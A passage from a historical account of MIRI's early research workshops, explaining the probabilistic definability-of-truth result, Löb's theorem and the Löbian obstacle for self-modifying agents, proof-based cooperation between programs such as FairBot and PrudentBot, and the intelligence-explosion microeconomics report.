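Muehlhauser's other reason was progress in the research, which he took as proof that the problems were tractable. This was MIRI's judgment of its own work, and the plan contains no outside assessment. The plan also weakens one of the main arguments for mathematics. In April 2013 MIRI had expected any suitably trained mathematician to grasp its problems very quickly. A year later it reported that newcomers to its workshops struggled to contribute and needed tutorials and more time. The people who had contributed most had read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, which MIRI planned to publish as a book, partly to help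 with recruiting.

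## The research workshops and their first result

MIRI planned to do most of its mathematics at research workshops. The first, in November 2012, produced what MIRI later called its first math result, a way for a mathematical language to describe the probabilities of its own sentences without the paradoxes that stop it from describing their truth.

### Workshops as a test

Yudkowsky's three visitors that November were Christiano, from UC Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz. All three already had ties to the institute. Christiano was a research associate, Herreshoff had occasionally worked with the institute on Friendly AI since 2007, and Barasz was one of the donors who provided that winter's matching fund.

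The Singularity Institute explained in its December newsletter that, besides testing team size, it had wanted to find out whether the problem was tractable. It had thought there was only a small chance of a significant result in one week. The participants estimated that their findings were worth one to three published papers.

Christiano arrived with the main idea. According to Yudkowsky, quoted in MIRI's April newsletter (MIRI, 2013), the four spent the week proving that one version after another couldn't work or wouldn't help a self-modifying AI, until they found one that looked as if it might do both. He said the breakthrough came a day after the workshop was supposed to end, which is probably why the dates are 11–17 November in the December newsletter and 11–18 on MIRI's later pages.

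This was encouraging, but one group of four could not show whether four was the right number. The April 2013 workshop allowed a comparison because MIRI planned it in two parts (MIRI, 2013). The original four would work with eight newcomers for nine days, then continue alone for thirteen. MIRI expected the later workshops that year to have four to eight participants. At about $5,000 each, nine such workshops would cost as much as an average full-time employee had in 2011. But only the July workshop stayed within the expected size, and the larger ones may have cost more.

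MIRI waited to hire new researchers mainly because it wanted to follow what it called "Lean Nonprofit" principles, testing ideas quickly and cheaply before committing to them. It was also somewhat short of money to hire them. It offered visiting fellowships to mathematicians who needed longer to learn the subject.

A week-long workshop suits people who think fast and already know the background, but it is a poor test of who could work on a hard problem for years.

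### The six workshops

MIRI called all six "Workshops on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". Its list gives these dates, numbers and results:

| Dates and place | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012, Berkeley | 4 | The result on truth and probability; an early probabilistic set theory |
| 3–24 April 2013, Berkeley | 12 | A better version of the November result; a paper on cooperation between programs; progress on the Löbian obstacle |
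| 8–14 July 2013, Berkeley | 8 | Proof that one way of learning mathematical patterns can fail |
| 7–13 September 2013, Berkeley | 11 | New test problems in decision theory; some progress on formalizing Wei Dai's theory of choice |
| 23–29 November 2013, Oxford | 11 | Early results on reflective agents and on probabilities for mathematical statements |
| 14–20 December 2013, Berkeley | 13 | Seven short write-ups, some developing results from Oxford |

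Yudkowsky was the only MIRI employee at any of these workshops and the only person at all six. The lists include 34 visitors, 13 of whom came more than once. By December the group included people from Harvard, MIT and Princeton. The institute's records show no earlier connection with several of them.

The July result was negative. Some mathematical statements have the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. It seems reasonable that the probability of a true statement of this form should approach 1 as more numbers pass. The participants proved that a method designed to do this can end up giving probability zero to true statements of a more complicated form, "for every number there is another number that passes this test". The twin prime conjecture, that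 beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2, has this second form.

In December the participants looked at related failures. Suppose there is good evidence that 90% of the numbers in some enormous range have a certain property. An arbitrary number from that range should have the property with probability 0.9. But an earlier proposal by Abram Demski, who had attended in July, gives a probability of about 0.5, as one participant explained in the discussion under *Results from MIRI's December workshop*.

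MIRI was slow to publish what the workshops found. The first draft of the November 2012 result took four months, and no one had written up the improved version from April when MIRI compiled its list. Participants in the December workshop therefore produced rough write-ups of their results on the spot or within days.

### From truth to probability

The November result concerns a limit that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. Take any consistent mathematical theory that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians can give each of its sentences a code number, so a statement about numbers can also be a statement about sentences. One might hope to define a property True, within the same language, such that for every sentence φ

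True("φ") if and only if φ

Tarski proved that this is impossible. With such a property, one could construct a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true". G would then be true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. The diagonal lemma, a standard theorem, provides a sentence of this kind for any property the language can express.

Logicians usually respond either by discussing the truth of one language's sentences only in a second, richer language, or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. In the excerpt published in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the four participants objected to the second approach because it leaves too much undefined. The language cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and many harmless statements about the language itself become undefined along with the paradoxes.

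Their own paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", replaces true and false with probabilities. It starts from a theory T, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic or set theory, and adds a symbol P to its language. P("φ") stands for the probability of φ, and φ may itself mention P. The probabilities have to be coherent, which Yuan, in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), defines by three conditions:

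- A sentence that is true by logic alone has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.

These conditions are equivalent to choosing a model at random, where a model is a mathematical world in which the axioms of T hold. P(φ) is then the chance that φ is true in the chosen world. The theorems of T are true in every such world, so they have probability 1.

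The paper's main requirement is the reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

For example, if the probability of φ is 0.7, P gives probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1/2", a probabilistic version of the liar sentence. There are three cases to check.

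Suppose first that P(G) is less than 1/2. By the reflection principle, the statement "P(G) is less than 1/2" has probability 1. But that statement is G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.

Suppose instead that P(G) is greater than 1/2. Then "P(G) is greater than 1/2" has probability 1. This statement implies that G is false, so P(G) = 0, which is again a contradiction.

So P(G) must be exactly 1/2. This does not lead to a contradiction, because the reflection principle applies only to intervals with some width. P gives probability 1 to "P(G) is between 0.49 and 0.51", and does the same for every narrower interval around 1/2. It cannot give probability 1 to "P(G) is exactly 1/2", because G would then certainly be false and have probability 0. The probability is split evenly between P(G) being very slightly below 1/2 and P(G) being 1/2 or very slightly above.

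The same reasoning gives a stranger result for the sentence H, "P(H) is less than 1". If P(H) were less than 1, the reflection principle would give H probability 1, so P(H) must equal 1. P therefore gives probability 1 to a false statement about itself. The error is smaller than any positive fraction, since P also gives probability 1 to "P(H) is greater than 0.999", and so on for any number of nines. Christiano considered this a minor drawback. He compared it to programming, where he never relied on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

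MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and said it was apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for this kind of reasoning. "Loophole" is fair, since the paper works around the theorem without refuting it. "Definition of truth" is a generous term for something that assigns H probability 1.

The participants hoped to treat sets the same way. In ordinary set theory, not every condition defines a set, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. If membership had probabilities, that set could be a member of itself with probability 1/2. Yudkowsky warned in March 2013 that the work on sets was at an even earlier stage and could easily fail.

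### Why such probabilities exist

The examples show what P must do if it exists. To prove that it does, the paper treats each way of assigning probabilities as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence. The proof has five steps:

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that give the axioms of T probability 1. A is not empty, and a mixture of any two of its members is also a member. It is also compact, which roughly means that a sequence of points in A cannot run off to somewhere outside it.
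2. For any assignment P in A, list all the true statements of the form "P(φ) is between *a* and *b*". Let *f*(P) be the set of assignments Q in A that give every statement on this list probability 1. In other words, Q is right about P.
3. *f*(P) always has at least one member. To find one, take a model of T, let the symbol P stand for P's actual values in it, and give that model all the probability. A mixture of two members of *f*(P) is also a member.
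4. Suppose that the assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on get closer and closer to P, that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on get closer and closer to Q, and that each Qₙ is right about its Pₙ. Then Q is right about P. If P(φ) is strictly between *a* and *b*, so is Pₙ(φ) from some point on. Every later Qₙ gives that statement probability 1, and therefore Q does too.
5. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists also use to prove that markets and games have equilibria, these conditions guarantee some P that belongs to *f*(P). This P is right about itself, so it obeys the reflection principle.

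The principle uses "less than" rather than "less than or equal to" because of step 4. The numbers 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on are all outside the range "at least 0.4 and at most 0.5", but they approach 0.5, which is inside it. If the principle included the endpoints, Q would have to give probability 1 to a statement even though none of the Qₙ had to, and the argument would fail.

### What the theorem leaves unsolved

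Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a suitable P exists but gives no method for finding one, and no program could calculate one even roughly. A coherent P gives probability 1 to everything T proves and 0 to everything T disproves, so such a program would separate the two groups. Logicians have long known that no program can do this for a theory that includes arithmetic. Yuan points out that people are uncertain about distant digits of π even though the axioms determine them. A coherent P has no such uncertainty, so it is a poor model of any reasoner with limited time.

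P also cannot be certain that it obeys the reflection principle. Suppose it were certain of this and of its own coherence. By the argument that P(H) must equal 1, P would then be certain that P(H) = 1. Since H is false if P(H) = 1, P would assign H probability 0, which contradicts the argument's conclusion. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, proves the stronger result that P cannot assign any positive probability to both properties holding together.

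This matters for the Löbian obstacle because an AI that used P could not fully trust even P, let alone a successor. When the draft came out, Yudkowsky said the result did not remove the obstacle. To remove it, the researchers would need a version that a computer could run and a worked example of an agent using that version to modify itself.

Fallenstein later found another defect, which *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes. In ordinary arithmetic, a probability greater than every number in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on must be 1. So H is false in every world that contains only the ordinary whole numbers. But H has probability 1, so P must assign all its probability to "non-standard" worlds, which also contain infinitely large numbers and infinitely small fractions.

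Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher in Munich who attended the Oxford workshop, described a consequence of this in a peer-reviewed article, *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015). Normally the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first ten has it, then one of the first hundred, and so on. Campbell-Moore points out that the construction badly fails this condition. H is again an example. If P(H) is less than 1, then for some number *n* it is less than 1 − 1/*n*. P gives probability 1 to the claim that such an *n* exists, but probability 0 to the claim that it is 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary number. Campbell-Moore's alternative avoids the problem but gives some sentences only a range of probabilities.

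*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a language, including statements about its own probabilities. The algorithm improves these probabilities over time and does not have to be coherent from the start. Yuan explains that the probabilities work like betting odds, and that an efficient betting strategy must not be able to win unlimited amounts at those odds without risking unlimited losses.

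The odds on a distant digit of π, for instance, must settle near one in ten for each possible value, or a gambler could keep winning by betting on one digit after another. The proof uses another fixed-point theorem and needs the gamblers to change their bets gradually as the odds change, much as the 2012 proof needs intervals with some width. The algorithm's beliefs about its own beliefs eventually become accurate. This answers the complaint that the first result could not be computed, though the beliefs may take a very long time to become accurate.

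### How mathematicians received it

MIRI published the draft on 22 March 2013, and it drew quick comments from Gowers and others. John Baez, a mathematical physicist at UC Riverside, wrote a Google+ post about it, which readers reshared 26 times, and then a longer article on his blog. He also attended the December workshop and wrote an introduction to its themes.

Yudkowsky had asked for feedback on LessWrong, where one reader noticed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial. It applied the reflection principle only to sentences that did not mention P, and assigning only 0s and 1s to those sentences would satisfy it. Fallenstein traced the error to a missing mark in the statement of the theorem. The proof did establish the stronger claim, and Christiano corrected the text. He also adopted a cleaner argument that Fallenstein suggested for step 4 of the proof.

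People outside the team had gone through the argument and it had held up, which was more valuable than praise. But some readers who liked the mathematics were less sure what it would do for AI safety. One saw no obvious connection. Another had become much more confident that MIRI would succeed in its mission, but still thought the chance was pretty low.

The result was slower to enter the academic literature. Christiano spoke about it at Harvard on 15 October 2013, and MIRI filmed the talk and posted it as *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). Later that month Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that Christiano was writing a version for a journal, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript. But Campbell-Moore's article, which appeared in December 2015, still cited the paper as unpublished.

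### From visitor to researcher

In April 2013 MIRI said that it might hire mathematicians or might not, and that it was more likely to once it knew how to produce research efficiently. The workshops gave it a way to watch possible recruits at work. The affiliations in MIRI's list show that six of the 34 visitors to the first six workshops later joined the institute:

| Visitor | First workshop | Affiliation then | First listed under MIRI |
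|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | April 2013 | University of Vienna | May 2015 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | University of Wisconsin | May 2015 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | UC Berkeley | August 2016 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | Stanford | August 2016 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | November 2017 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | May 2015 |

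The last column gives the first workshop at which each person was listed as MIRI staff, which may be well after MIRI hired them. Fallenstein and Soares were almost certainly the two Friendly AI researchers whose hiring MIRI announced in March 2014, although the list still gives their old affiliations for a workshop that May.

Fallenstein was a mathematics student who had already written about logical uncertainty on LessWrong. The institute made Fallenstein, Herreshoff and Barasz research associates in December 2012. Fallenstein then attended four of the next five workshops, and MIRI had seen a year of Fallenstein's work before it offered Fallenstein a job.

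Soares had attended only one workshop, in December 2013, before the March announcement that he was joining, and he was still learning some of the mathematics. When he read the truth paper a second time, he did not yet know enough topology to follow the fixed-point argument. He was running MIRI eighteen months after the workshop.

Four of the eight newcomers in April 2013 eventually joined the staff, a high proportion for one event. MIRI had not found all four through the workshop, however. Critch had helped to found CFAR and Fallenstein was already an associate, so the workshop tested two people whom MIRI knew through its older networks. Steinhardt, another of the eight, was not won over, and by October he was one of MIRI's critics in the conversation with Karnofsky. None of the three visitors from the original workshop appears in later lists of MIRI staff, and by November 2017 Christiano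 was at the AI company OpenAI.

Muehlhauser also tried to interest the visitors in strategy. In October 2013 he was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and getting some of them to join.

MIRI later separated beginners from experienced researchers. It invited only veterans to its seventh workshop, in May 2014, and from May to August 2015 it held six three-day introductory workshops, each on a single topic such as decision theory or logical uncertainty. Scott Garrabrant, then at UCLA, attended the first. *Logical Induction* appeared sixteen months later with Garrabrant as lead author. Three of his four co-authors, Critch, Soares and Taylor, had attended their first MIRI workshops in 2013.

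## The open problems the institute published

MIRI planned to publish descriptions of open problems in Friendly AI so that the many mathematicians who couldn't attend a workshop could see what there was to work on. In its April 2013 strategy, MIRI assigned the descriptions to Yudkowsky, who was already drafting an explanation of the Löbian obstacle.

Muehlhauser had first suggested such a list in April 2011, the month he arrived as an intern. That August, the institute made clarifying the open problems the first task in its strategic plan. In the comments on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, one commenter explained that the document would outline the research that did not have to be secret. Another expected that formalizing the problems would be "by far the toughest part".

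Muehlhauser wrote a stopgap himself, a broad list of questions called *So You Want to Save the World*. He called it only a first step and thought he had probably stated all the problems rather poorly. One reader noticed that he had misdescribed the "5-and-10 problem". In the real problem, an agent must choose between $5 and $10. It supposes that it will take the $5, remembers that it always takes the larger sum, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5.

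In 2012 Muehlhauser set out a fuller plan in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*. Yudkowsky would write a series of LessWrong posts, and Muehlhauser would then lead a team that spent several months turning them into an academic document. He estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers. That July he told supporters to expect the first posts in late August. In late September a reader asked whether the series was still coming.

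It appeared in pieces, starting the following spring. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a page that collects writing on the subject, dates the second and third items:

| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2013 | What an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself (no. 1 in the series) | MIRI technical report, 93 pages |
| 6 June 2013 | How an agent can trust a successor like itself (no. 2) | Draft of about 20,000 words, posted on LessWrong for comment |
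| 13 December 2013 | The same problem, explained less technically | LessWrong post |
| 23 January 2014 | How programs can cooperate by proving things about each other | Preprint, after an earlier draft |

Even then the list was far from complete. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in October 2013 that his own next job was to describe open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". In June 2014, MIRI was still planning an overview of its research problems and considering cash prizes, perhaps for a certain kind of solution to the Löbian obstacle. The list remained incomplete partly because the series depended on Yudkowsky, who was also writing a novel and attending every workshop.

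### Löb's theorem

The work on successors and the work on cooperation both use a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or any stronger theory. Because sentences have code numbers, T can express the statement "T proves φ" for any sentence φ. Logicians write this as □φ. The theorem is:

If T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ.

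The arrow means "if … then". Anyone who relies on T presumably believes "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ. Löb showed that T can prove this statement for a given φ only when it can also prove φ itself.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". The diagonal lemma, which also provides the liar sentence, guarantees that ψ exists.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a calculation that arithmetic can carry out. Together, ψ and □ψ give φ, so T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "□ψ → □φ".
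2. By assumption, T proves "□φ → φ". Joining the two statements, T proves "□ψ → φ".
3. But "□ψ → φ" is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. Since T proves ψ, it proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

Gödel's result about consistency is a special case. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then "□φ → φ" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. If T could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

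### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". They had done most of the research and refined it with Barasz and Christiano at the first two workshops. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

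The paper models an AI that acts only on proofs, because Yudkowsky worried that errors could build up as an AI rewrote itself many times. If each of a million rewrites has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Proofs avoid this buildup because anything proved from true axioms is true, however long the chain of reasoning. Yudkowsky thought this standard was realistic for self-modification, because a computer chip is a very predictable environment.

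Let G be the statement that the agent achieves its goal. The agent takes an action *b* only if its theory T proves "*b* → G". Suppose it is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that it will lead to G.
2. The agent cannot simply check everything the successor will do. If it could foresee all those actions, it would have little reason to build something more capable. It needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will lead to G.
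3. The agent knows the successor's code, so T proves that the successor will take an action *b* only if T proves "*b* → G".
4. To finish the argument, the agent has to get from "T proves that *b* leads to G" to "*b* leads to G". So T must prove "□(*b* → G) → (*b* → G)" for every action *b* the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "*b* → G" for every one of those actions, including useless and disastrous ones. No sound theory would do that, so the agent cannot complete the proof and must not build the successor.

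This is the Löbian obstacle. It is odd because the agent already relies entirely on T whenever it acts, yet it cannot approve another agent that does the same. The obstacle also affects an agent that builds no other agents, because when a plan depends on its own later decisions, its later self is in the same position as a successor.

Giving the agent a stronger theory than its successor lets it complete step 4, but only for a limited number of generations. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves about actions and the goal is true. An agent using T₁ can approve a successor using T₀, but that successor lacks the extra assumption, so it can approve only agents with a still weaker theory. An AI meant to improve itself would therefore be able to prove less after every rewrite. If it started with T₁₀₀, it could begin a chain of 100 generations, the last of which could not approve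 a successor even as capable as itself.

One reader of the December post, *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, suggested checking the successor's rule instead of its results. The agent would prove only that the successor never acts without a proof in T and never builds anything that lacks this restriction. That proof is easy, but it doesn't show that what is provable in T is true, so it does not satisfy the agent's original rule. The reader also recognized that no agent in the chain could adopt a better logic.

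### The partial solutions and their defects

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes technical ways around the obstacle. One makes the chain of weaker theories infinitely long. Each theory Tₙ is ordinary arithmetic plus the assumption that Tₙ₊₁ can be relied on if none of the numbers up to *n* is the code of a proof that set theory contradicts itself. For any particular *n*, arithmetic can check those numbers one by one. If set theory is consistent, the check finds no such proof, so an agent using Tₙ can approve a successor using Tₙ₊₁. The theories still get weaker, but never weaker than arithmetic.

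The construction escapes Löb's theorem because none of these theories can prove that the check will pass for every *n*. An agent in the chain therefore can't prove that its descendants will never reach some enormous *n* at which the trust stops. It is also hard to see why an AI's confidence in its successors should have anything to do with the consistency of set theory.

Another method, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same theory in every generation. A simple version uses an unspecified whole number K. The theory T includes the rule that if T proves a statement about K, and K is greater than 0, then the statement is true of K − 1. An agent may act only if T proves that nothing will go wrong in the next K steps.

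The successor takes over one step later and acts only if T proves that nothing will go wrong in the next K steps. Using the special rule, the first agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong in K − 1 of those steps. It checks the present step directly, which gives it the K steps it needed. Since K could be any number, the line of agents stays safe indefinitely. Löb's theorem does not apply because the agent never concludes that what T proves about K is true of K itself.

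This works for goals like avoiding a disaster, which an agent can achieve one step at a time. It works less well for a goal like curing a disease some day, because an agent could meet the requirement for the next K steps without curing anything.

The larger defect is that both methods are for agents that reason with certainties. The paper extends them to partly unknown but still deterministic environments, and makes what it calls a very crude extension to probabilities. Anything proved in T stays proved, whatever the agent learns later. But new evidence can lower a probability from 99% to 5%, so an agent cannot assume that its successor will still find a plan promising after learning more.

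A further problem is that an agent with limited computing time cannot examine every option, so it cannot be sure of choosing the best. It could accept any option above a certain standard, but this rule is too weak, since the agent might replace itself with a much worse one that just meets the standard. It could also follow a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and rewrite itself whenever it proves that the new version would be an improvement. Yudkowsky thought this criterion was not specified well enough. The paper left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it is uncertain.

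### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem stops an agent from trusting its copy, but it also lets two copies cooperate. Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky developed this idea at the April 2013 workshop and published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so most game theorists expect two rational players to defect and end up with 1 point each. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued instead that two players who know they reason alike should expect to make the same choice and therefore cooperate. He called this superrationality.

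The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea by letting each player submit a program that can read the other's source code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. MIRI cited this as one of its examples of philosophy becoming mathematics.

The simplest program of this kind, which the paper calls CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate with each other, and no other program can exploit them. But if one has an extra comment in its code, they defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A program could instead run the other's code to find out what it will do, but if both programs try this, neither ever finishes.

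FairBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, assuming that what arithmetic proves is true. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

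1. By the definition of FairBot, if arithmetic proves A, then B is true, and if arithmetic proves B, then A is true.
2. So if arithmetic proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true. Arithmetic itself can prove this, because it follows directly from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
4. Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

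Vladimir Slepnev, a research associate at the institute, had found this result earlier but not published it. FairBots cooperate because they look for a proof of cooperation, though without working through the argument, mutual defection might seem just as likely. Two copies of a program that looked instead for a proof of defection, and cooperated unless it found one, would both defect by the same argument, even though such a program might sound more generous.

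The proof does not depend on the details of the code, so FairBots cooperate even if they are in different programming languages. They do not need to use the same axioms either, as long as both sets are strong enough to carry out the argument. A FairBot that assumes arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues did not regard this as kindness. They gave the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could in principle mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so it is in effect a CooperateBot. Nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus staying mild.

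PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- Arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- Arithmetic, with the added assumption that it is consistent, proves that the opponent will defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

The added assumption is necessary. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so without the added assumption it cannot prove that FairBot will defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot would then fail to cooperate with FairBot or with its own copy.

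These are the outcomes when the program on the left meets each opponent:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Only CliqueBot defects | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Only PrudentBot defects | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

Two of the authors wrote a computer program that works out such matches, and used it to check the paper's results.

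PrudentBot needs to test its opponent against a third program. If a program of this type considers only how its opponent will treat it, and it can be proved to cooperate with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. It cannot distinguish the two opponents, because both can be proved in arithmetic to cooperate with it.

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program someone submits, someone else can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. The paper's less arbitrary example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that can be proved in arithmetic to cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards the wrong behavior. The researchers did not expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could not find a satisfactory definition of the best program that excludes such cases.

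They also acknowledged the limits of their result. People cannot read each other's source code, and even programs would need a perfectly reliable way to exchange theirs and possibly an impractical amount of computing time. Games with several good outcomes are also harder. Two FairBots can agree to cooperate, but the theorem does not settle how three programs should divide a prize when any two could outvote the third.

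### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the first publication in the series, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. The paper contains no theorem of the kind described above. The mathematician I. J. Good had introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, but hardly anyone had tried to study it formally.

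A very simple model shows why the answer matters. Suppose an AI improves itself by 1 unit, and each unit of improvement enables it to find another *k* units. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2 units, and the AI soon stops getting better. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In reality, *k* would change, falling as the AI used up the easy improvements or rising as it discovered better methods.

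Yudkowsky looked for evidence in past cases, such as the growth of the human brain and the progress of chess programs, and discussed how to interpret it. Because the same history can support opposite conclusions, he proposed that people on each side write down the curve they believe in and state which possible curves the historical record has ruled out, which would at least show where they disagreed.

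MIRI's *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013) presents the report as one of the open problems of the research program, but Muehlhauser later classified it as strategic research. His label fits better, because a mathematician can work on FairBot without knowing anything about AI, whereas the report's question requires someone who understands economics, computing and evolution, and its answer depends on facts. MIRI had said it could not easily buy this kind of research.

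Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up the problem, and MIRI opened a small mailing list for technical discussion. The only follow-up Muehlhauser mentioned in his review of 2013 was a study that MIRI itself had commissioned from Katja Grace on how fast algorithms had improved in six areas. He thought it was too early to judge, since other researchers usually take several years to build on such work.

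### The objection that real AI does not use proofs

Many readers doubted that agents acting on proofs had much to do with AI. One argued that a self-improving system could just as easily resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions, and that nobody would study Löb's theorem to make either of these safe. The reader asked why this model was more relevant than a dozen others, and guessed that spreading concern for global welfare would reduce the risk from AI more efficiently.

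Another reader answered that no one can prove all self-modifying systems safe, because some kinds are not. A single worked example of a system that provably keeps some property as it changes would be a large step forward, whatever other models people might think of.

Yudkowsky granted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it by comparing it with chess. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. Knowing this is not enough to build Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not describe even the unlimited program would be confused about the rules or about what playing chess involves, and would have no hope of building a practical one. He thought people who could not say how an unlimited agent should trust its successor were similarly confused about self-modification,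 though he admitted that he could not be certain the comparison held.

Writing down an ideal agent exposed a difficulty that few people would have noticed otherwise, since trusting a copy of oneself looks easy. Whether solving the ideal case helps in practice depends on how people build AI. Deep Blue approximated the perfect chess player by searching as many continuations as it had time for. Developers build today's AI systems by training them on large amounts of data, not by simplifying an ideal agent that reasons from axioms, and nobody can extract a proof from such a system that justifies what it does.

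MIRI's leaders half expected this. In October 2013 Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to an unrelated AI project 30 years later and making its system safe. The project would have to care about safety from the beginning and design its AI accordingly. Muehlhauser added that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, and that a design meant to be safe from the start would look very different. So even a correct theory could be of little use if the builders chose another design.

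### What became of the problems

MIRI eventually published the promised overview, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which replaced the numbered series. The agenda covers problems that its authors considered tractable, uncrowded and focused, and that people could not leave for early versions of the AI to solve.

Cooperation between programs has come closest to a full solution. FairBot, as originally defined, searches through infinitely many proofs. The 2014 paper claimed that a version that limits the length of the proofs would also work. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a general theorem for limited proof searches and used it to show that such programs can cooperate.

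Others have found different programs that cooperate with their own copies. People who all want to cooperate might still choose different programs, so it matters whether these programs would also cooperate with one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compares several, including FairBot, a generalized PrudentBot, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

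Other researchers and, increasingly, AI companies have taken up the question about returns on intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and is mostly about the decisions people would then face. In 2026 Anthropic's system card for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, referred to recent models' ability to "accelerate their own development". Yudkowsky had to rely on evidence from brains and chess programs in 2013, but companies can now measure some of these returns directly. AI speeding up its own development shows that the returns are positive, but not whether they are large enough for the process to keep accelerating.

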